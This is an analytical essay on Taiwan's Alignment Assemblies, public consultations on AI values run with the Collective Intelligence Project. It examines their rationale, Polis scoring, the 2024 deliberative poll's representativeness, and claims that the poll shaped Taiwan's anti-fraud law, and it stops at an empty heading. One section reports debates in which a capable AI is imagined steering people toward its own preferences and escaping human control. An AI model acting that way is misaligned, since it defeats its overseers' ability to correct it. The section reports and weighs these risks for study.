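# Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies and the case for public input into AI values

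## What Alignment Assemblies are and the argument for them

Alignment Assemblies are public consultations on artificial intelligence (AI). The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, began the programme in early 2023, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) joined that May under its first minister, Audrey Tang. Some assemblies were online surveys, and others were group discussions among a cross-section of citizens. The organisers believe the public should have a say in decisions about AI that a few companies now make alone.

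The term "Alignment Assemblies" covers two activities. In one, citizens advise a government on AI policy, such as how to handle fraudulent advertisements that use AI-generated faces. In the other, citizens choose values that a company then trains its model to follow. Governments can act on the advice without any model being retrained, and the reverse is also true, so success at one activity is weak evidence about the other. Supporters often switch between the two without saying so.

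### Who sets a model's values today

In AI research, alignment means making a system act as intended and according to acceptable values. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, split the task into the technical problem of how to build values into a system so that they govern its behaviour and the normative problem of what those values should be. Alignment Assemblies try to solve only the normative problem.

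Labs mostly set out how a model should behave in a value document, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. According to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*, Anthropic based an early constitution on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, principles from the AI company DeepMind, parts of Apple's user agreement and its own research. Training then pushes the model towards answers that fit the listed principles. Another common technique uses people's judgments of large numbers of individual answers instead of a list, so the values stay implicit.

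Steingrüber and Baum point out that neither technique settles who should choose the principles. A lab can train on principles that its staff wrote, that ethicists derived from a theory, or that the public voted for, and the training works the same way in each case. At present the company writes the principles and can change them on its own.

### The programme and its first pilots

Divya Siddarth, previously at Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, previously a research engineer at Google DeepMind, founded CIP in August 2022, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023). The launch announcement, which Siddarth and Huang wrote with Jasmine Wang, lists Wang as a third founder. CIP called itself an incubator for new ways of governing "transformative technology", meaning technology likely to change society significantly.

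The assemblies started in February 2023. In March, Tang and CIP took the project to the Summit for Democracy, a White House initiative. On 25 May the Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) became an official partner, with a public dialogue planned for July and workshops for August. The ministry's *Alignment Assemblies* gives the project's aim as a Taiwanese consensus on the needs and risks of AI that could inform policymakers and developers. Tang stepped down as minister in May 2024 and was Taiwan's ambassador-at-large for cyberspace governance by December 2025, when Tang recorded an episode of Doom Debates, a podcast about the risk of human extinction from AI.

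CIP's own list of the 2023 pilots, on the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* page, shows how far apart their questions were. ("Generative AI" is AI that produces text, images or sound.)

| Partner or setting | What the organisers asked | Where the answers were to go |
|---|---|---|
| Summit for Democracy | What do policymakers around the world expect generative AI to do to democracy? | A picture of opinion, with no particular decision attached |
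| OpenAI | Which risks of AI language models does the US public want developers to measure and reduce? | Tests of models, release criteria, standards and regulation |
| moda | How should Taiwanese policy, and a public "Ideathon", respond to generative AI? | The Ideathon itself, then policy over the following year |
| Anthropic | By what principles does the public want AI to behave? | A constitution on which to train a model |
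| Creative Commons | What should this licensing foundation do when AI developers train on works under its licences? | The foundation's own position |

The Anthropic pilot was the only one that gathered people's views on what values a model should have and led directly to a model trained on those views. The OpenAI pilot was about what to test for, and Taiwan's was about policy.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) took no money from the AI developers and kept editorial control, Democracy Technologies reports. But the group of people involved is small. CIP's launch post, *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, lists Tang among the five members of the assemblies team, so Tang's accounts of the programme's success come from someone who helped run it. According to The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, Huang was researching social impacts at Anthropic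 by 2025.

### The supporters' case

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), which Siddarth co-wrote, distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in its development, wider sharing of its profits, and public influence over its governance. Alignment Assemblies belong under governance. A company that gives its chatbot away to everyone has democratised only its use.

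No single text lays out the argument for the assemblies from start to finish. Put together from CIP's writings and Tang's, it has four premises:

1. The values in AI systems affect everyone, and reasonable people disagree about them.
2. Labs should not settle those values alone.
3. Ordinary people can give judgments that are both representative and informed.
4. Those judgments can change laws and models.

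The premises about people's competence and about results depend on evidence of who took part, what they learned, and which statutes and models changed. The premises about disagreement and about the labs' authority can be tested by argument.

CIP's argument for Alignment Assemblies starts from what its whitepaper calls the transformative technology trilemma. CIP argues that people who think about powerful technologies tend to assume that society must give up one of three goods: progress, participation or safety. "Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety as private firms race ahead, and the public participates only as customers and investors. "Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation, on the view that the technology is too dangerous to leave to more than a few trusted companies or states. "Shared stagnation" gives up progress through heavy regulation or a halt. CIP proposes a fourth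 path, with better methods for finding out what groups of people want and new kinds of institutions to carry it out.

This is a useful description of the existing camps, but it doesn't show that the fourth path exists. CIP more or less concedes this when it says that many promising mechanisms lack data on how well they work in different settings. The pilots were meant to supply some of that data.

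In its launch post, CIP criticizes the present arrangement more directly. Technologists build, investors decide what gets built, regulators try to avert the worst risks, and everyone assumes that the public good will follow. CIP thinks this fails for AI because the technology is so general and spreads so fast. It argues that market incentives among a few firms cannot replace a public vision, and that policy is slow and its tools are coarse. CIP therefore wants to put public input into the models themselves and the structures that control them, which also explains its choice of partners. Siddarth told Democracy Technologies that CIP began with tech companies because they were already making the consequential decisions.

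Tang gives the most ambitious version of the argument in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, November 2025). Tang argues that a few people in a few companies select the training data, set the objectives and define what counts as aligned. They publish general specifications but apply and enforce them in private. Tang compares this to social media in the 2010s, when platforms wrote global rules at headquarters and enforced them with filters and reviewers. In that period, Facebook failed to stem the Myanmar military's disinformation against the Rohingya. Tang's preferred model is Community Notes, the X feature that attaches a volunteer's correction to a post only if people with differing views rate it helpful.

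The comparison is suggestive but loose. Volunteers on Community Notes correct individual posts after publication, whereas a lab has to give its model some general dispositions before any conversation starts. Tang's leading example is also a loose fit, because it uses public advice on policy to support public choice of model values. The essay opens with Taiwan's 2024 assembly on AI-made scam advertisements, which Tang credits with new anti-fraud laws, and presents it as a demonstration of how AI alignment must work. But those laws regulate advertising on platforms and did not require any developer to change a model's values.

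### Do a model's values really bind anyone?

The easier half of the first premise to defend is that reasonable people disagree about the values. Steingrüber and Baum add that the disagreement extends well beyond morality, since an AI system also has to weigh law and manners, and people differ over which should take priority. People even disagree about whether such questions have a true answer. A lab therefore can't justify its rules by showing that they are correct. Steingrüber and Baum call this a "justificatory gap", which a democratic procedure might fill with a political justification instead of a theoretical one.

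Whether the values *affect everyone* in a way that calls for everyone's consent is a harder question. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its user because its makers disapprove. According to Steingrüber and Baum, this is coercion only if the user has no easy alternative. Someone who can switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher is like a customer at a vegan supermarket, who may be annoyed but can shop elsewhere. On this view, the remedy for objectionable values set by labs is competition among differently aligned models, and no assembly is needed.

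One reply is that alternatives can disappear. If a single assistant becomes the standard way to shop, or if all the big models have much the same outlook, the freedom to leave is worth little. I think a better reply, and the decisive one in many cases, would start from uses of AI that people never chose. Tang's examples include drafting laws, grading exams and screening welfare applications.

When a welfare agency uses a model to screen claims, applicants cannot take their claims to a different model, so they are subject to that model's values however competitive the market is. But because the agency chose the model, it should answer to the public at least as much as the lab that made it.

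In the AI Frontiers essay, Tang recommends both public participation and laws, modeled on a Utah statute for social media, that let users move their data from one service to another. Such laws would make it easier to leave a model but wouldn't give anyone a say in how it behaves.

The essay also reproduces a chart in which GPT's answers to questions about values match local people's answers less closely the more a country differs culturally from the United States. This is good evidence that a model's values are those of particular people. It is less clearly evidence for the assemblies, because the pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic consulted Americans.

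### Why not leave it to governments, or to experts?

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the political philosopher Himmelreich (2022) accepts that AI needs democratic control but denies that this requires new procedures. He argues that broad participation overlaps with existing governance structures, consumes resources, which leads to injustices of its own, and can leave popular moral blind spots in place. His argument rests on the view that the public is owed a democratic justification only when a system coerces people, pervades their lives or organises their cooperation. States do all of these things, but he argues that AI systems by themselves do none of them. He concludes that elected institutions should set the broad rules and leave detailed design decisions to specialists.

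CIP answers that elections are poorly suited to this job. The whitepaper calls nation-state voting and representation "crude approximations of collective values", and the launch post notes that societies are still arguing over the basics of social media regulation. The slowness of governments is a weak argument by itself, since a government can be slow and still be the only body with a mandate. A better argument is that legislatures can set broad rules, but they don't write value documents, which are full of detailed choices. One such choice is whether an assistant will put an email into gender-sensitive language, and specialists in machine learning have no special authority over it. Himmelreich also published in January 2022, months before ChatGPT, and the claim that AI does not pervade people's lives is much harder to defend now.

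Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive side of government more democratic. A ministry that asks citizens what to do about AI and takes their answers to parliament is a fair example. The charge of redundancy is therefore a weak objection to moda's assemblies. It is a stronger objection to a consultation inside a private company, which is not accountable to voters and may ignore the result.

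Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, respond to eight similar sceptical arguments. They argue that all eight are misconceptions, though they accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

A gap remains even if Himmelreich is wrong. "Labs should not decide alone" does not entail "the public should decide". Ethicists might do it. Steingrüber and Baum take this option seriously and find the usual arguments against it incomplete:

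- Supporters of public choice may appeal to the wisdom of crowds. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as their number grows. Real voters rarely meet those conditions. A panel of experts could invoke the same theorem, and it presupposes a correct answer, which sits awkwardly with doubts about whether value questions have one.
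- Experts need not claim certainty. They can assign a probability to each moral theory and choose the option with the highest expected value across all of them, a rule known as maximising expected choiceworthiness.
- A democratic procedure rests on values too, such as equal votes or inclusive discussion, and someone has to justify those before the procedure can justify anything else.
- People who disagree deeply may agree only on rules too thin to govern a model. Somebody must then fill in the rest, and the original worry about imposed values returns.

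Steingrüber and Baum favour hybrids of expert judgment and public input over rule by experts, with safeguards against AI monopolies and against models that are all aligned alike. Their position supports the second premise as worded, because it rules out a lab deciding alone. But it gives the public only a share in the decision, and the size of that share depends on how well ordinary people judge.

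### Values for a system that no one can control

Many AI safety researchers would raise a different objection, that choosing good values achieves nothing if nobody can make a powerful AI follow them. Tang has debated this at length with two of its proponents.

One is plex, a pseudonymous writer with a decade in the AI safety field. In plex and Tang, a published conversation, plex describes how alignment could fail as AI systems build their successors. Each generation has to pass on its good values intact, and without a general theory of how to ensure this, some generation will probably fail to do so. Public steering would not catch the error, because a sufficiently capable AI with its own preferences can influence people until they ask for what it already prefers.

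Tang replied that societies should practise on today's systems first. They should learn to control social media's recommendation algorithms, use those algorithms to improve human coordination, and only then build more capable AI, in the form of local "stewards" that each serve one community. plex liked every step except the last, arguing that a powerful system with limited aims tends not to stay limited and that companies whose AI has fewer limits will make more money. Tang responded that the Montreal Protocol forced industry to develop substitutes for Freon, the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, before those substitutes were viable at scale. plex answered that nobody has yet held back a technology of comparable economic and strategic importance to AI.

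Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, said Tang's proposals made sense for a world with a century of trial and error ahead of it. But if AI systems begin to improve themselves within a few years, and do it in weeks, he argued, there may be no second try. Tang agreed that such a takeoff is plausible and replied that Taiwan began preparing for the next coronavirus straight after SARS, without knowing when it would come. That is a good reason to start now, but not a reason to expect to finish in time. When Shapira supposed a takeoff only six months away, Tang replied that the nearness of death can make people more selfless, which left open whether there would be enough time.

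Tang said in that debate that writing humane values into a model's constitution is not "bulletproof", because the system can always interpret the text perversely. A constitution written by a thousand members of the public has the same weakness as one written by a company's staff. Tang also conceded that if humanity fails to move to AI designs whose workings people can inspect, "we're certainly doomed", and declined to put a probability on that failure.

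None of this gives labs a better claim to decide alone, because a model beyond anyone's control is no more likely to follow the company's values than the public's. The objection does undercut a larger promise in the AI Frontiers essay, where Tang warns that AI built without public attentiveness may escape human control altogether. Tang doesn't explain in either debate how consultation would itself make a model controllable. The link is indirect, because people who are used to deciding things together might agree to slow down or to demand safer designs. After the conversation, plex found that link credible and counted Tang's work on coordination among the most useful approaches anyone had taken, but still expected that strong AI would require a theory of alignment first.

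## Who took part in Taiwan's assemblies and what they concluded

The supporters' third premise is that ordinary people can give judgments that are both representative and informed. Two exercises in Taiwan help test this. In 2023, moda combined an open online survey with two workshops. In March 2024, it held a deliberative poll, in which a sample of citizens answered a survey, discussed the subject and then answered again. The 2024 poll is the better test because most of the 2023 participants took part because they were already interested in AI.

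### How Polis finds agreement

moda ran the 2023 survey on Polis, open-source software that Taiwanese civic technologists had used since 2015 on questions such as whether Uber should operate legally. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain the method. An organiser posts an open question and participants write short statements in response. The software shows each statement to other participants, who can vote agree, disagree or pass but cannot reply.

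The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Few people vote on every statement, so the software fills each blank with that statement's average vote. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

Next, the software groups people who vote alike. It first compresses the table into a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. It then sorts the people on the map into two to five groups. It never analyses what the statements mean.

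The last step is to look for agreement across the groups. For each group, the software takes the number of agree votes plus one and divides it by the number of votes plus two. It then multiplies the results for all the groups:

score = (agree₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agree₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2) × …

The added one and two keep each group's fraction close to one half while few of its members have voted, so a couple of early votes can't push it to zero or one.

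Suppose there are two groups, one of 90 people and one of 10, and everyone votes. If 81 people in the large group and one in the small group agree with a statement, it has 82% support overall but scores only 82/92 × 2/12, or about 0.15. If 63 in the large group and seven in the small group agree, overall support falls to 70%, but the score rises to 64/92 × 8/12, or about 0.46. A statement therefore can't score highly on a large group's support alone. The score also shrinks as groups are added, so it can't be read as a level of support. A statement that 70% of every group supports scores about 0.49 with two large groups and 0.34 with three.

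The wording of a statement strongly affects whether people agree with it. Small and colleagues report that in the Uber survey, opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but accepted that taxi services could improve. Statements mild enough to offend nobody will tend to do well.

In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) objects to calling the result consensus. People ordinarily reach a consensus by talking to one another, whereas Polis computes a pattern from votes cast separately. The head of a Dutch civic association told Connor that his group gave up on Polis after one trial because it saw "no substantive connections" between the statements on which people supposedly agreed. The objection to the word is fair, but it is a less serious problem for the Taiwanese project, since moda used the survey mainly to pick topics for people to discuss face to face.

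### The 2023 survey

By 1 August 2023, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements, according to *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The average voter judged about 21 statements, a sixth of the total. Polis sorted 260 of the voters into three groups: one optimistic about AI tools, one fairly neutral, and one that cared more about human contact. The other 143 were presumably left out because they cast fewer than seven votes.

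Participants agreed most on statements that are hard to oppose. Of those who voted on each, 95% wanted AI-generated content to label its sources, 92% wanted public servants trained before they used AI at work, and 92% said that final judgment belongs to humans. Slightly fewer, 88%, said that AI standards should take account of different cultures and not just one country's views, a statement somewhat closer to the question of whose values an AI follows.

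The disagreements are more useful to a policymaker. Forty-two percent of voters agreed that AI would bring an age in which people give up on truth altogether, while 36% disagreed. Voters also split 55% to 34% over whether fear of new technology is exaggerated and people can benefit from it without understanding it. The ministry lists trust in the government's own use of AI as another divisive topic, but only 5% disagreed on that question, while 36% agreed. Most of the 48 voters must have passed, which looks more like uncertainty than conflict.

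Some of these percentages are based on very few people. The statement that AI is a tool and that professionals must still check what it tells them has "100 percent" agreement, but from only 27 voters. Polis's own formula gives high agreement a lower score when few people vote. If those 27 votes came evenly from the three groups, the statement would score about 0.75, while one with 95% agreement among 185 voters would score about 0.82.

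### The Taipei and Tainan workshops

moda held the workshops in Taipei on 26 August and in Tainan on 2 September, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*. A team from National Chengchi University ran them. Each day opened with a short play, in which an office worker enters an AI-assisted picture in a photo competition and a judge objects. Participants then sat at six tables, each with its own topic, such as intellectual property or the government's internal use of AI. They discussed risks first and policies afterwards.

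Most groups wanted a way to trace AI-generated work to its sources, and most were happy for AI to act as a coach or judge as long as people shared in the decision. They also asked whether workers or employers would gain from the labour AI saves. At one of the two workshops, most people saw no need to separate AI entries from others in competitions, while participants at the other concluded that organisers should distinguish them.

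Most of the 95 participants had contributed to moda's Ideathon and volunteered to take part, and the rest were experts and scholars whom moda invited. The group was not representative of Taiwan's population, and moda had not tried to make it so. Over 60% worked in digital technology or design, about 40% were under 30, and 61% were men.

In their account for Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the organisers warned that participants might not fully grasp their assigned topics and that most people don't understand AI well enough to judge its practical problems. They thought deeper analysis needed people with training or direct experience, and they recommended narrower topics and more varied recruitment. Yet the same account calls the participants "sufficient to serve as the legitimate foundation and primary reference for national governance", a claim the figures don't support. The figures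 are consistent with the organisers' warning. The choice of participants did suit the workshops' more modest purpose of helping to shape the next Ideathon.

### How the 2024 deliberative poll worked

Deliberative polling tries to address a problem with ordinary surveys, which often record views that respondents have barely considered because most people have little reason to study a policy when their one opinion will hardly count. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, a paper from the political scientist James Fishkin's group, presents the method as a way to learn what the whole public would think if it could consider an issue under good conditions. Organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced information and time for discussion, and then survey them again.

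Taiwan held its poll online on the afternoon of 23 March 2024. The poll was about how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", roughly the accuracy and reliability of what people see online. Most of what follows comes from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*.

Recruitment began with 200,000 text messages from the government's official 111 number. The messages drew 1,760 valid replies, or 0.9%. The organisers chose people from this group to match the population by gender, age and place of residence. On the day, 447 people attended, in 44 groups of about ten. Twelve groups consisted of "digital practitioners" and 32 of other citizens.

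Seven experts had reviewed the briefing booklet, which set out arguments for and against each proposal. Participants watched two short videos and then discussed the proposals by video call, moderated by Stanford's software instead of a person. In the version that Fishkin's group describes, the software queues speakers, gives each 45 seconds, prompts quiet members, intervenes when someone is uncivil, and polls the group on whether it has covered a proposal before moving on. Each group chose two questions to put to a panel of academics. Participants then took the second survey, and 436 people completed both, according to *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024).

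### What the participants concluded

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the organisers counted 6 to 10 as support. The table shows selected results, with changes in percentage points.

| Proposal | Support after discussion | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' generative AI should draw on diverse sources | 90.1% | −2.7 |
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | about 89% | +2.6 |
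| Government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Government should impose large fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms it | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass review | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should teach users to recognise AI-generated content | 82.7% | −9.3 |
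| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 79.4% | −4.3 |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 55.6% | −27.5 |

The first discussion topic was whether to strengthen self-regulation by platforms or supervision by government, and the poll didn't settle this. About 85% of participants held platforms primarily responsible, and about 86% held the government primarily responsible. At least 71% must therefore have agreed with both, although two parties can't each be primarily responsible. Participants could agree with both because they rated each option separately instead of choosing between them.

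In their summaries, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and Liu both highlight the 85% as support for self-regulation by platforms and leave out the slightly larger figure for government. A reader of either summary could easily conclude that the Taiwanese public wanted platforms to police themselves, when most participants also wanted heavy fines.

Discussion made people more cautious. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gives a before-and-after comparison for 16 proposals, and support fell for 14 of them. Most of the falls were small and left large majorities in place. The exception was compulsory disclosure of algorithms, where support dropped from about 83% to 56%. The ministry doesn't explain this drop, but one guess is that participants heard that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help scammers evade detection.

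*The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, a news release from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, lists as the first outcome that the public should take part in making AI rules. The published survey results don't measure support for this. The closest item is the rating for citizen oversight of fact-checking. The organisers' summary of the group discussions includes the idea, so some participants raised it, but the summary doesn't show how many agreed.

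### How representative were they?

Tang has described the 447 participants as "statistically the same as the wider polity". This is reasonable for age, as 29% of those who completed the poll were 60 or over and the rest were divided about evenly between younger and middle-aged adults. But it is inaccurate for education and work. About 88% had been to college, including 34.7% with graduate degrees, and 92.7% used a computer or the internet at work, compared with 53.6% of Taiwan's workers, the figure the organisers had set out to match.

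Weighting didn't correct this. The organisers adjusted the results for gender, age and region, giving more weight to answers from groups with too few participants. They could also have adjusted for education and computer use, but Spada and Peixoto (2025) point out in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* that weighting can only correct for traits that someone has measured. It can't correct for people's willingness to volunteer or their confidence in discussing AI with strangers.

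The low reply rate, 0.9%, makes such hidden differences more likely. In the international records that Spada and Peixoto examined, the median acceptance rate for invitations to citizens' assemblies and similar bodies is 4%, which already worried them. Liu notes that Taiwan's organisers texted randomly generated numbers, and some of those may not have belonged to anyone, so the comparison is a little unfair to Taiwan. But even if the rate were several times higher, the sample would still consist of people who were unusually willing to take part.

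The ministry's report gives two different accounts of how the digital practitioners joined. In one passage, the organisers recruited about 50 of them separately, through companies and social networks, and placed them in five groups. In another, 12 of the 44 groups were made up of practitioners, and 573 of the 1,760 replies to the text messages came from practitioners. If the published results include people whom the organisers sought out because of their jobs, the sample was not purely random.

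The size of Taiwan's poll is less of a problem. Half of the bodies in Spada and Peixoto's records had 40 participants or fewer, and a random sample of that size can miss the public's true view by 15 points. With more than 370 people, as in Taiwan's poll, the margin falls to about five points, although it covers only random sampling error and not any bias from who chose to reply.

Spada and Peixoto also point out that once people talk, their answers depend on who else was in the room, and a bigger sample can't fix this. The two workshops of 2023 suggest the same. Running many separate groups and averaging their answers would help, and it works best when every group rates the same fixed list of proposals. Taiwan partly did this with its 44 groups, although they all watched the same videos and heard the same experts.

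### The case for a small random sample

Fishkin's group would reply that the poll should be compared with the other ways governments hear from the public. Open consultations draw the most motivated people, and turnout in some elections and referendums is so low that a good random sample may represent the public better. This argument is persuasive, since the 447 poll participants were a far broader group than the 95 people at the workshops, and a ministry that relied on its usual industry contacts would have heard from an even narrower group. But it supports only the claim that the poll was better than the alternatives, which is weaker than Tang's claim that the participants matched the nation.

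Fishkin's group discusses an objection from the political philosopher Cristina Lafont that would apply even to a perfect sample. She argues that participants who change their minds no longer speak for people who never had the discussion. In Taiwan, for example, support for compulsory disclosure of algorithms fell from 83% before the assembly to 56% afterwards, and a minister who wanted to follow public opinion rather than the assembly would use the first figure. Fishkin's group answers that the second figure estimates what everyone would think after the same process. That answer is coherent, but it makes the result only as good as the briefing and the sample. Taiwan's sample lacked people with less schooling and less use of computers, who may well have reacted differently to a discussion about algorithms.

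Spada and Peixoto think organisers should stop claiming that such assemblies represent the whole population. They should instead show that an assembly brings in people whom existing institutions leave out, or that it keeps organised minorities from dominating a decision. Taiwan's poll does badly on the first count because it included too many graduates. It does better on the second, since a technology company can lobby a committee much more easily than it can lobby 447 people picked largely by chance.

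### Did discussion inform them?

The direct evidence of learning is weak. The average score on a knowledge quiz rose by about half a correct answer, from 3.48 to 3.97. Participants thought they had learned more than that, giving an average of 7.56 out of 10 when asked whether their knowledge of AI had increased and 9.52 for their understanding of the challenges facing AI development. They rated their own group discussions, the deliberative part of the method, lowest at 7.01, compared with 8.00 each for the briefing booklet and the expert session.

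The poll looks better on changes of opinion, which are indirect evidence of whether participants thought about the issues. Participants became less supportive of most of the proposals, whereas people who had merely absorbed the organisers' enthusiasm for regulation would have become more supportive of almost all of them. Their view of AI also became more mixed. The share who saw a positive effect on daily life rose by 9.3 points to 76.5%, while the share who saw a negative effect more than doubled, to 34.9%. Both increases are what one would expect of people who had thought about a technology with real benefits and risks.

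The cause of these changes is less certain. The organisers surveyed the same people before and after the event, but their report mentions no control group of similar people who took both surveys without attending. When Fishkin's group held a deliberative poll on climate policy in the United States in 2021, it surveyed a control group of 661 alongside the 962 people who deliberated. Without a control group, one can't separate the effect of discussion from the effects of the briefing, news in the meantime, or taking a survey twice. The 27.5-point fall on disclosure is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the 2.6-point rise on detecting AI content, which both the ministry and Liu highlight, could easily be noise. Trust in moda rose by 9.2 points, and some of that may be because participants were being polite to their host.

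Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists four topics, all concerning the duties of large platforms in dealing with false or misleading content. A few proposals concerned language models, such as the one on diverse sources and another, with 87.9% support, that Taiwan's AI evaluation centre should test models for information integrity. But nobody asked participants when a model should refuse a request, how it should treat a moral disagreement, or whose wishes should prevail when a user and a company want different things. Participants were advising a ministry on policy, and an AI lab writing a document on its model's values would find little to use in their answers.

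## Whether the assemblies changed Taiwanese law

The supporters' fourth premise is that the public's judgments can change laws and models. Their main example for laws is Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of July 2024, which Tang credits to the deliberative poll of that March. The evidence for this is weak, because Taiwan already applied most of the Act's main rules to online investment advertisements before the poll, and the published results don't cover the measures Tang describes. The poll may still have made the Act easier to pass.

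### Tang's account

According to Tang, three ideas from the participants survived a final vote. More than 85% of participants were happy with the package, and the rest could live with it. Tang says it became law as a result, only two months after the assembly. Tang also says deepfake investment scams were down by more than 94% throughout 2025, and calls the problem "all but solved".

Tang has described the ideas in several other talks. In one, Tang says advertisements should carry a digital signature so that viewers know who paid for them. In another, Tang adds that a platform should be liable for a victim's full loss, and that the government should slow connections to a platform's videos instead of censoring them.

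The timing is a little off. The cabinet approved the anti-fraud bill on 9 May, almost seven weeks after the poll, as the Taipei Times reported. Parliament passed it on 12 July, nearly four months after the poll (Chung, 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). Tang also counts a May 2024 law on digital signatures, but it covers electronic signatures in general and doesn't regulate advertising.

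### What the Act requires

*Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, by the law firm Winkler Partners, describes the duties the Act places on large advertising platforms. The first list of these platforms from moda included Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. The platforms must verify who places and who funds each advertisement, for example by digital signature or by matching a bank account, and normally show both names. Advertisements that use an AI-generated likeness of a person must carry a label.

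When the police or a ministry notifies a platform of a suspected scam advertisement, the platform has 24 hours to remove or block it. A platform that fails in these duties may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser. Fines run from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about US$7,000 to US$345,000). For serious or persistent violations, the government can also slow a platform's traffic or block access to it.

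The identity duties took effect on 1 January 2025. In May, moda fined Meta NT$1 million because two Facebook advertisements didn't disclose who had placed and funded them. It was the first penalty under the Act. The Taipei Times reported that the opposition legislator Hung Meng-kai had criticized the ministry the day before the fine for acting slowly on 15 complaints. The minister, Huang Yen-nun, replied that police had passed on the cases only on 1 May. He said there were no grounds for more fines because Facebook had removed the other offending advertisements within 24 hours.

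A fine of about US$33,000 means little to Meta, but moda fines each advertisement separately, so many violations could become expensive. On 30 December 2025, parliament lowered the threshold for high-value fraud from NT$5 million to NT$1 million and let the authorities flag suspicious accounts. Legislators also urged moda to supervise advertising platforms more strictly, according to the Taipei Times.

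### What was already law

Taiwan had begun changing its law on online investment advertisements before moda joined the Alignment Assemblies programme. The cabinet approved a draft amendment on 13 April 2023, six weeks before the partnership began (summarised in Tseng and Huang, *Executive Yuan passed draft amendments to “Three Anti-Scam Laws”*). It became law on 28 June 2023 (Presidential Office's official gazette, *總統府公報 第 7670號*, 2023).

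The amendment banned investment advertisements that impersonate celebrities and required platforms to name whoever placed and funded an advertisement. It also made platforms jointly liable for victims' losses unless they removed an illegal advertisement once they knew about it. A platform could be excused from some or all of that liability if it had earned nothing from the advertisement, or if it had not acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

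That September, the Ministry of the Interior approved enforcement rules that gave platforms 24 hours to act on a police notice. The ministry's targets included advertisements that misused the name of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

The table compares these rules with the 2024 Act and with the poll.

| Measure | Investment advertisements, by October 2023 | All advertisements on large platforms, 2024 Act | Published poll result, March 2024 |
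|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the advertiser | Required | Required, with identity checks | None |
| Joint liability | Yes | Yes | None |
| Removal within 24 hours of notice | Required | Required | None |
| Fines on platforms | From NT$120,000, rising for repeat violations | NT$200,000 to NT$10 million | 85.5% wanted large fines for misuse of AI |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Not required | Required for people's likenesses | 89.7% wanted platforms to make users label it |
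| Slowing a platform's traffic | No | Yes, for serious violations | None |

The Act went further than the 2023 amendment by extending the rules beyond investment advertisements, making platforms check identities and adding labels for deepfakes. But joint liability and the requirement to name advertisers cannot have come from the poll, since both were in force nine months before it was held.

### What the participants asked for

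Tang has said the ministry texted people to ask what to do about deepfake fraud in advertisements. The message that someone submitted to the fact-checking site Cofacts is an invitation to an assembly on using AI to make information more reliable, and doesn't mention fraud or advertising.

The poll and the Act match most closely on fines and labels. Taiwan already had fines, and about 92% of participants supported labels before any discussion. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that the groups leaned towards giving each user a "unique anonymous digital ID", which is quite different from making advertisers show their names.

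The published results also don't include a vote on the three ideas as a package. Tang's "more than 85%" may come from the 85.3% who held platforms primarily responsible for information integrity, or from the 85.5% who wanted large fines.

The ministry is more cautious than its former minister. One passage of its report is headed "Advocating for Legislation based on Public Feedback", but there the ministry claims only that the feedback "aligns with" a draft the cabinet had recently released, not that the feedback influenced the draft.

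The groups did ask how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies, and whether fines would be larger than the profits from breaking the rules. The Act addresses these questions by requiring foreign platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and by setting higher fines than the 2023 amendment. But any official drafting a law for Facebook would have faced both questions without an assembly.

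Tang may well be right about what people said in particular rooms. The power to slow a platform's traffic is the provision most likely to show the assemblies' influence, because the 2023 amendment contained nothing like it. Stanford's software transcribed the discussions, so the claim can be tested. If a transcript contains the idea and an earlier government draft does not, that would be good evidence that the participants contributed something new.

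The poll's effect on moda's own work is easier to trace. On 17 April 2024, less than four weeks after the poll, the ministry discussed participants' views with international technology companies. Most participants had wanted Taiwan's AI evaluation centre to test the companies' language models. The companies responded positively to this idea, but the discussion did not legally oblige them to allow the tests.

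### What the 94% figure counts

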